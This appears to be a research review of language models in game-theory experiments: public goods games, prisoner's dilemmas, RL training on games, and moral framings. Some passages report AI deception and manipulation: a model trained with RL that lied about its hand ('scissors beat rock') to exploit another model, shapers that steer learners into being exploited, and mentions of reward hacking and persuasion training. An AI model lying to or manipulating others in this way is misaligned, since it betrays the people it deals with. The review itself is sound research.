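### Free-riding when players can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a public goods game played by seven copies of a model for 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose to join either a sanctioning or a sanction-free institution and decided how many of 20 tokens to put into its pot. The experimenter multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that institution's members. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each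 token spent gave another member 1 token as a reward or took 3 away as a punishment.

With all seven players in the sanctioning institution and nothing spent on rewards or punishments, each would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if no one contributed. Players would get back only 0.23 tokens for each token they contributed, so a selfish player would contribute only to gain rewards, avoid punishment or encourage others to contribute.

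The table shows averages for each model. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Tokens contributed | Joined sanctioning institution | Free-riding | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
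| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns of play. The four models without reasoning became more cooperative over time, while o1-mini's contributions declined towards zero. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. At high effort, it switched back and forth between cooperation and defection, as o1-preview did. When the researchers changed the payoffs and wording for Llama and o1-mini, each model's pattern stayed largely the same.

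The models' explanations fit these patterns. Arguments for cooperation were 63 percentage points more common in the explanations of models that became more cooperative than in those of o1-mini, which more often referred to Nash equilibrium and free-riding.

The free-riding figures make the case against reasoning models look stronger than it is. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and Affonso found that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its reasoning capability does. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. Contributing less also didn't always mean earning less, since o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort both contributed much less than GPT-4o Mini but earned more.

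### Newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, published in October 2026, compared three models from that period with three newer ones that reason before answering. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 against scripted opponents. Some opponents were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating while they exploited it.

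The reasoning models did not cooperate less overall. The older models' cooperation rates ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all three newer models fell between 52% and 57%. With generous opponents, the newer models cooperated 91% of the time, compared with 74% in the older experiment, although the older figure seems to include human players.

The researchers conclude that reasoning models rely more on the opponent's strategy, but most of that change comes from Google's models. The opponent's strategy explained 32% of the variation in Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation that the experiment's other factors didn't explain, and 86% in Gemini 3 Flash's. The share stayed at about 95% for Anthropic's models and fell from 72% to 69% for OpenAI's. The prompts also differed, because only the newer models had to explain every choice in the main experiment.

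Cooperation changes greatly in the last of the 20 rounds, which averages over all rounds don't show. The table shows how often each model cooperated with a generous opponent in that round.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3 Flash: 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2: 0% |

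GPT-5.2 played as a self-interested player would, cooperating while it had something to gain and defecting when no later round remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reasons, but it never defected in that situation. The ability to reason therefore doesn't determine what a model does when defection has no consequences.

### Did older models misread the games?

The same researchers tested the models on a harmony game, in which cooperating is always better for the player. A cooperator earned 8 points if the other player cooperated and 7 if not, while a defector earned 7 and 3 respectively. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did.

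The older models' explanations show two kinds of mistake. Some tried to match the opponent's behaviour, although the better move was the same whatever the opponent did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote that defecting would guarantee at least 7 points, but it would earn only 3 if the opponent defected too.

This suggests that some of the older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was a habit of matching cooperative opponents, largely regardless of the payoffs. In the harmony game, their mistakes made them cooperate too little, so the finding doesn't show that misunderstanding made them more cooperative.

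A more direct example comes from the public goods game studied by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B explained that contributing all 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Contributing everything does maximize the project's earnings, but it doesn't follow that it maximizes Llama's own payoff, since a player in a group of seven gets back less than a quarter of each token contributed. Llama also cited possible rewards from other players, which could have made contributing worthwhile, so the choice was not purely a mistake.

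Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for generosity in the dictator game. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99% of Li and Shirado's trials, and it is hard to see how a model could overlook that giving points away leaves it with fewer. All five reasoning versions gave less. This is therefore better evidence than their defection in the prisoner's dilemma that reasoning changes more than how well a model understands the game.

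### Reasoning about the opponent

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed how a model's choice develops as it reasons. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, high enough that cooperating with tit-for-tat scores better than defecting, and asked which move best served the model's long-run interest.

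After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut it off and asked two multiple-choice questions: which strategy the opponent was using, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. In one round against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's probabilities for the opponent's strategy fluctuated for about 34 sentences before settling on the correct answer. Within about five more sentences, its probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high.

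The same thing happened on a larger scale. Over the first ten rounds against this opponent, the model assigned an average probability of 65% to the opponent's actual strategy and 60% to defecting. These rose to 98% and 92% over the next ten rounds, and to 100% and 98% over the last ten. Within a single round's reasoning, the model also tended to change its answer about the opponent before it changed its choice. A player who cares only about points should defect against someone who always cooperates.

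The next table shows the average probability of defecting if the model had to choose before reasoning, and after it had finished.

| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that reasoning usually helps the model find the best move. But the best move against the first three opponents is always to defect, so any general increase in defection would look like better play. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperating earns more in the long run, reasoning made the model's choices worse.

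The model's errors with tit-for-tat came partly from abandoning a correct answer. In 95% of the rounds that ended with the wrong strategy, it had identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections built up in the history, it increasingly mistook the opponent for one that always defects. Each round of mutual defection earned both players 1 point instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating. The model thus cooperated less both because it successfully exploited one opponent and because it misread another. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one 14-billion-parameter model, so stronger models may avoid this misreading.

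### Thinking longer or different training?

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 changes both how much the model thinks before choosing and how its developer trained it. The October 2026 comparison has the same problem, as its researchers acknowledge, because the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety tuning.

To isolate the effect of thinking before a choice, researchers have to keep the model fixed and vary only its reasoning. Li and Shirado did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 30B, and all three cooperated less with reasoning, though Claude only slightly. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning and also found that thinking before a choice reduced cooperation.

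Reasoning made little difference to cooperation in Affonso's repeated games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by less than a percentage point. But the standard versions could also write some text before choosing, so they may have done a little reasoning too.

Effort settings allow a finer comparison than turning reasoning on or off. In the game with sanctions, o3-mini contributed more on average at higher effort, whereas one would expect it to contribute less if reasoning made models selfish. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. The high-effort figures come from one run, so they are weak evidence either way.

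#### The content of the reasoning

The amount of reasoning is only part of the explanation. *The Memory Curse* compared models with and without written reasoning in games of up to 500 rounds, where each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. In the game where reasoning lowered its cooperation most, Llama 3.3 70B, with 80 past rounds in its prompt, cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. The researchers chose each model's worst game for this comparison, and Llama cooperated fully with reasoning in the other three. They suggest that when a model reasons, it spends much of its text listing past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

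They then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 past rounds in the prompt, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in a trust game it had not been trained on. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned partly to cooperate and partly to think further ahead.

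#### Isolating the effect of training

A model keeps the effects of its reasoning training even when reasoning is switched off. When *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects* set the newer models' thinking effort to the minimum, they still cooperated in the harmony game, apart from a single defection by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their better understanding of that game therefore seems to come largely from training, though even minimal effort may allow some reasoning. Reasoning training alone is evidently not enough, because two smaller open reasoning models, from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, didn't reach full cooperation there.

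Developers may train a model differently for use with reasoning on and off, so Qwen's drop from 100% to 0% could partly reflect that difference in training.

Researchers can study the effect of training by testing saved versions of one model from different points in its training, as *Avalon-M1* (2026) did for a model undergoing reinforcement learning. Later versions contributed less to a public good but also wrote longer reasoning, so the study did not separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning longer before a choice. Testing every saved version under the same set of limits on reasoning length would separate them. It would point to training if later versions cooperated less than earlier ones at the same length, and to reasoning before the choice if a single version cooperated less when it reasoned longer.

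## What does reinforcement learning on games do to cooperation?

Researchers can also train a model on the games, using the points it earns as the reward. When two models each learn to raise their own score in a prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting. But the result depends on the reward and the opponent, and models have also learned to reciprocate, to exploit their opponents, and to teach them to cooperate.

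### Why two learners end up defecting

Reinforcement learning changes a model in many small updates, each making the moves that scored well in the games just played more likely. The other player's moves in those games are already fixed, so the update doesn't account for any later change in how that player behaves.

Suppose a player in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game cooperates with probability p and the opponent cooperates with probability q. The player's average score per round is

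1 + 4q − p(1 + q).

Only the last part depends on the player's own behaviour. Lowering p raises the score whatever q is, so every update favours less cooperation.

If both players cooperate 80% of the time, each earns 2.76 points per round. A player who drops to 70% while the other stays at 80% would earn 2.94. The algorithm therefore moves both players to 70%, and each then earns only 2.61. Each player's update is based on the correct gain from their own change (0.18 points) but leaves out the larger loss from the other player's change. Later updates repeat this until both players always defect and earn 1 point.

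Repeating the game encourages cooperation only if the opponent reacts strongly to the player's moves. Suppose both players cooperate 80% of the time overall, and a point in the next round counts for 90% of a point now. Cooperating then earns more than defecting only if the opponent is about 63 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the player cooperates than after it defects. With tit-for-tat the difference is 100 percentage points, so a model that trains against a fixed tit-for-tat player should learn to cooperate. If two learners both react too weakly, each earns more by defecting. Each also loses points by returning the other's cooperation, so training can remove what reciprocity they had.

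This problem is much older than language models. As *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) recounts, Leibo and colleagues found in 2017 that agents learning independently ended up defecting in more complex games too. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding a penalty for inequality to each agent's reward. Like guilt in the Fehr–Schmidt model, this penalty can make exploiting a cooperator unattractive, but it doesn't make cooperating with a defector worthwhile.

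### Training language models on their own scores

Language models start out with habits learned from human text, and these might protect them from this decline. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in three games of ten rounds each:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the moves A and B and didn't name the game.
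- **Splitting items.** Two players divided hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points apiece to a player. Both players knew all the values. Each stated how many items of each kind it wanted, and if the claims exceeded the supply, the players shared the items in proportion to their claims.
- **Splitting coins.** Two players divided ten coins in the same way, but each coin was worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player privately received rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand valued the coins more. The players exchanged messages before making their claims.

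In the coin game, the players do best overall if they report their hands honestly and give all ten coins to the one who values them more. That player earns 100 points and the other earns nothing, but the roles change from round to round, so each averages 50. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points.

Piche and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model plays a group of games that start from the same conditions. For each move, the algorithm adds up the points the player earned from that round onwards, counting later rounds slightly less, and subtracts the average for the other games in the group. The result is the move's advantage. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the two-player version, the model played against itself, and each side's advantage counted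 only its own points.

Small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores started above those of mutual defection and drifted down. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy players, then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved straight to greedy play. In the item game, the models learned to claim everything, including items worth little to them. In the coin game, they told each other the truth about their hands, but then both claimed all the coins.

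A model that trained against a fixed opponent learned to lie. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B in the coin game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which used low reasoning effort and did not learn. After about 50 updates, Qwen began to exploit its opponent. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the other player might be lying. A model trained against GPT-5 Nano learned similar tricks, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

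### Training a model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. It gives each move a credit of

Cₜ = Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · Hₜ, where Hₜ = γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …

Aₜ is the player's own advantage in round t, and Bₜ is the opponent's advantage in the same round. Hₜ is the sum of the player's own advantages in earlier rounds, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 so that recent rounds count most. The coefficient β sets the strength of the added term, and when it is zero, the method is ordinary GRPO.

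The added term favours moves that help the opponent when the game has gone better than usual for the player (Hₜ is positive), and moves that hurt the opponent when it has gone worse (Hₜ is negative). For example, when the opponent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting gives the player 2 fewer points and the opponent 3 more. If β and γ are 1 and nothing changes in later rounds, cooperating gets more credit than defecting when 3Hₜ is greater than 2. The player therefore learns to cooperate if it has so far done more than two thirds of a point better than usual, and to defect if it has done worse than that.

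Advantage Alignment assumes that the opponent tends to choose moves that it expects to score well. The player makes the opponent's helpful moves more attractive by rewarding them. An earlier method, LOLA, predicted the opponent's next update directly and learned tit-for-tat, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment requires knowing the opponent's points during training but not afterwards.

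Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way eight times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with constant cooperators. Against a constant defector, they cooperated once and then defected. The table shows the average points per round in the other games, in the same order as the players in the first column. In the item game, the cooperators and defectors followed fixed rules. In the coin game, they were models trained with GRPO, the cooperators on the two players' total points and the defectors on their own points.

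| Players | Splitting items | Splitting coins |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two reciprocal agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Reciprocal agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Reciprocal agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The reciprocal agents earned far more with each other than defectors did, and defectors gained little by exploiting them. But the reciprocal agents also took more than their share from partners who never retaliated. They had learned to cooperate with players who could punish them, which is different from valuing the other player's payoff.

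Piche and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to train a new model against a fixed reciprocal agent, and the model learned to cooperate. It was still only raising its own score, but defecting against this opponent did not help it do that.

The method isn't yet reliable. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

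Cooperation may not require a special update, however. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that ordinary training led to cooperation when agents played against a wide variety of opponents. The agents learned to adapt to each opponent during play, so an opponent could pressure them by making cooperation more rewarding than defection. Agents that pressured each other this way ended up cooperating.

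Piche and colleagues also varied the opponents by having the model play half its games against earlier versions of itself. But without the added term, all of these runs still ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar to one another to have the same effect as a wide variety of opponents.

### Steering what an opponent learns

A player can also learn to influence another player's training. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduces a method for this called ShapeLLM and tests it with pairs of Gemma 2 2B models. One model in each pair was an ordinary learner, which updated after every 20-round game to raise its score. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and was rewarded for its total score over all five. It could therefore benefit from a move that lowered its score at first but changed what the opponent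 learned. The shaper's prompt also listed how often each combination of moves had occurred.

The table shows average points per round after training. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the version with a bonus, the shaper received 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, while the opponent's payoffs stayed the same.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
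|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 and 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated often at first. The shaper soon cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it until it was exploiting the opponent almost all the time. Opponents that started by cooperating 25%, 50% or 75% of the time all ended up being exploited this way.

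The opponent's final score of 0.10 is surprising because every update was meant to raise its score, and it could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting. A player that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it may have had few chances to discover that defecting scored more. Longer training might have corrected this.

The same method helped both players when the shaper benefited from cooperation. In the stag hunt, two ordinary learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper consistently hunted the stag. In the prisoner's dilemma with a bonus, all runs reached mutual cooperation, even though the opponent could have earned more in any single round by defecting. So a player with a strong enough preference for mutual cooperation can teach a self-interested learner to cooperate.

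A preference for the highest combined total doesn't work as well. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with both players' points, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. Cooperating always raises the total, so the shaper has no reason to retaliate in any single round. The cooperators that Piche and colleagues trained on total points had the same weakness.

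ShapeLLM works only on an opponent that is still learning. Developers could avoid this kind of steering by keeping a model's weights fixed, but a learner can still exploit a fixed model, as one did with GPT-OSS-120B. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one very small model, which replied with a single word, so larger models that can negotiate may behave differently.

### Effects on other decisions

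Training a model to exploit others in one game can make it more selfish elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then tested it on the dictator game, on social value orientation (how it divides points with a stranger) and on a questionnaire about narcissism. It was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original model.

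The dictator game is the most informative of these tests. A model that had only learned how to play against cooperative opponents would have no reason to give less as a dictator, because the recipient can't respond. The drop in giving could mean that the model puts less weight on the other player's payoff. But training might also have taught it to treat any question about points as a request to maximize its own, or to play a selfish character. The questionnaire result would fit the last explanation particularly well. Training another model to maximize points in a game with no other player could help separate these explanations, since that model would have had nobody to exploit.

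In work first posted in 2024, researchers also used rewards to encourage moral behaviour, training models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two ethical traditions. One reward depended on whether the model's actions followed a rule of conduct, and the other depended on their consequences. Training with moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. Together with Jiao and colleagues' results, this suggests that models can carry both selfish and moral habits from one game to others.

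It is less clear how far such habits spread beyond games. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extended earlier work in which models trained on insecure code went on to give malicious advice and write that humans should be enslaved. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in the scoring of its tasks. It sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The step from a prisoner's dilemma to a dictator game is much smaller than those examined in these studies, so neither contradicts the finding about selfishness.

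### Cooperation before and after post-training

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This can affect cooperation even if the training has nothing to do with games, for example by changing how models respond to a long history of play. *The Memory Curse* reports that some models cooperate less when the prompt contains more past rounds. When the models did not write out their reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 99% with one past round to 25% with 80, while Gemma 3 12B always cooperated at both lengths.

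In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined when in training this effect appears. They compared three versions of each of seven open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, with either the previous two or the previous 40 rounds in the prompt.

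Averaged over six games, showing the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after further training. Most of the larger drop came from supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate examples, and the last 3 points could be due to chance. In the further training, four of the seven models were also trained directly on preferred answers instead of by reinforcement learning with a separate reward. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

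The next table shows average cooperation rates with 40 past rounds visible. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player gives up some of their payoff. The threshold project resembles a stag hunt because it succeeds only if enough players join.

| Game | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with three players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
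| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Threshold project | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The base models' higher cooperation rates don't necessarily reflect more concern for the other players. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 53 to 54% of the time regardless of how much this benefited the others, close to the rate expected from random choice. In the public goods game, halving the return on contributions lowered cooperation by about 3 points in the base models but by 10 points in both later versions. Post-training may therefore have reduced cooperation partly by making the models more responsive to incentives. But random choice can't fully explain the base models' behavior, because they cooperated far more than half the time in the last two games.

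Testing only single decisions could give the wrong impression of how the final training step affects cooperation. In a public goods game, this step raised cooperation by an average of 9 points over supervised fine-tuning alone when the game had one round, but lowered it by 1 point when the game was repeated. In the volunteer's dilemma, it raised cooperation by 3 points in the one-round game and lowered it by 7 in the repeated game. The size of these differences varied widely among the seven models, but in the volunteer's dilemma the change from the one-round to the repeated game was in the same direction for all of them.

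The history also affected choices when the prompt said that the current round was the last. In the public goods game, showing past rounds instead of hiding them lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 12 points after the further training. A self-interested player would ignore the history in the last round. The models may have been reciprocating other players' past behaviour or continuing a pattern. The effect again differed greatly from model to model.

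Later reinforcement learning can also increase cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed one model, Nemotron-Cascade 8B, through seven stages of training. A late stage of reinforcement learning, meant to improve instruction following, raised the model's cooperation in single decisions and with both the shorter and the longer history. But the longer history still reduced its cooperation more than it reduced the base model's.

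### Social skill and willingness to cooperate

Training can make a model better at understanding and influencing other players without making it more cooperative. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which some players have secret roles. In Werewolf, for example, the villagers try to identify the hidden werewolves and vote them out. In Avalon, players approve or reject teams for a series of missions, which hidden evil players try to sabotage. The researchers trained small open models, most with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

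Rewarding a model only for winning worked poorly. In Werewolf, the model's win rate reached 88% during training but ended at 38%. A win depends on many messages, votes and mistakes by other players, so the reward gives little information about which of the model's choices helped. The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. The Assassin can win at the end of the game by identifying a good player called Merlin, so winning depends largely on one inference. A model trained only in this role improved steadily, and its messages became shorter.

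More specific rewards produced clearer gains. Rewarding Qwen2.5 7B for correctly identifying the other players' sides in Avalon raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues had models send one message before a vote on a team and rewarded them for moving the vote in a given direction. Success rates rose by 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

A harder test of influence used the Minion, a player who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The Minion was rewarded for getting others to vote for an innocent player it had chosen. That player's share of the votes rose by 29 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B and 12 for Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 2 to 6 for the other three models.

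A player who misjudges the situation gains little from trying to influence others. Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen3 4B, without training it, to plan how to influence the other players in Werewolf, and the villagers' win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When the prompt also asked it to work out the hidden roles, the win rate rose to 34%.

The researchers then trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying roles and for moving group decisions in a useful direction. In six-player Werewolf, that side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In the nine-player version, trained villagers won between 72% and 96% of their games against nine different models playing the werewolves.

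These gains don't show that the models became more willing to make sacrifices for other players. Members of a team win or lose together, so helping a teammate doesn't conflict with self-interest the way it does in a social dilemma. The training also taught villagers to expose werewolves and taught Minions to protect them, so the same skills served whichever side the model was rewarded for helping. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained to persuade could use this ability to deceive people or exploit their biases.

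Better social reasoning and greater willingness to cooperate are therefore separate results of training, so a developer who wants both has to train and test for both. Affonso's finished models fit this conclusion because they differed much more in cooperation than in strategic skill.

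## How well do results from games predict behaviour elsewhere?

Training a model on one game can change how it plays another. A company that wants an agent to negotiate or share a codebase needs to know whether play in games also predicts behaviour in that work. It may not, because the famous games are described in models' training data and the points have no value outside the game. Real work also involves laws, promises and third parties that a payoff table leaves out.

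### Altered versions of famous games

Textbooks and websites have described the prisoner's dilemma so often that a model could recall the standard answer without working out which move the payoffs favour. Researchers can check for this by changing the game so that the standard answer is no longer correct.

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large on the prisoner's dilemma and altered versions of it. Each model played 16 rounds against copies of itself and against simple programs. The original payoffs were T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. One altered version kept these payoffs but named the moves after those in the stag hunt. Another kept the original names but swapped the values of T and R, which turned the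 game into a stag hunt.

The new names made little difference to the stronger models, but Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponents. The new payoffs had a larger effect, and many models moved from defection towards cooperation, some only after several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were more cautious and often missed the higher payoff.

A model that defected in the altered game may have been responding sensibly to earlier rounds rather than reciting the standard answer. Cooperating is the better choice in that game if the other player is at least one-third likely to cooperate, which can seem doubtful after several rounds of mutual defection. Models that did well may not have worked out the new incentives. The two older Claude models and Llama already cooperated with their copies in every round of the original game, so they could have done well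 in the new one without noticing the change.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used a version of the ultimatum game with a clearer right answer. A responder who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder who wants the most points should reject any offer below 40. Of twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters, only R1-Distill 7B, the one reasoning model, did so reliably. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen3 32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as the model applying a remembered threshold from the ordinary game, in which people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total.

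The names of the moves can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the prisoner's dilemma. The larger ones cooperated almost every time when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, all four models chose erratically. Studies that use the original names may therefore measure a response to the word "cooperate".

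The best reply to the memorisation objection is that models can also solve problems they haven't seen. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models trained only on games with two or three moves per player. On games with five to seven moves, the more successful training method raised the share of answers close to equilibrium from 2% to 61%. Models can evidently learn a general method, but these models seem to have had little such skill before the training, when only 2% of their answers were close to equilibrium.

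### When the highest payoff requires doing wrong

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, added moral stakes to the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. In one story, the model runs an AI company that competes with a rival and can violate users' privacy. Suppose 100 people adopt one of the two products in a month. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50 users. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the total to 60, or 30 each. Violating privacy therefore wins a company more users whatever its rival does.

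In the other stories, a business partner can break a contract by under-reporting earnings, and a manufacturer can save money by harming the environment. Each model also played neutral versions of the games. Its opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and the prompts set no goal. The table shows cooperation rates across both games.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
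| GPT-4o Mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The neutral games predicted the models' ranking well but not their rates. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.91, yet GPT-4o and o3-mini had the same neutral rate and differed by 21 points in the other column. The high correlation also comes from an easy test, because both columns used the same games and opponents.

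Backmann and colleagues conclude that no model behaved morally throughout. But their score counts every defection as a moral failure, including defection against an opponent who always defects. A model that only reciprocated would score just a little above 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 55.8% may partly reflect reciprocation, since it matched its opponent's previous move more closely than any other model. Retaliating against a partner who has broken a contract is easier to justify than retaliating in a way that harms users or the environment.

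Most models behaved best in the contract story and worst in the privacy story. Breaking the contract hurts the other player, while violating privacy hurts people outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models treat business partners better than competitors, but the stories differ in too many ways for us to isolate the cause. All nine models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early.

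### Small changes to the prompt

When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased some of the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points.

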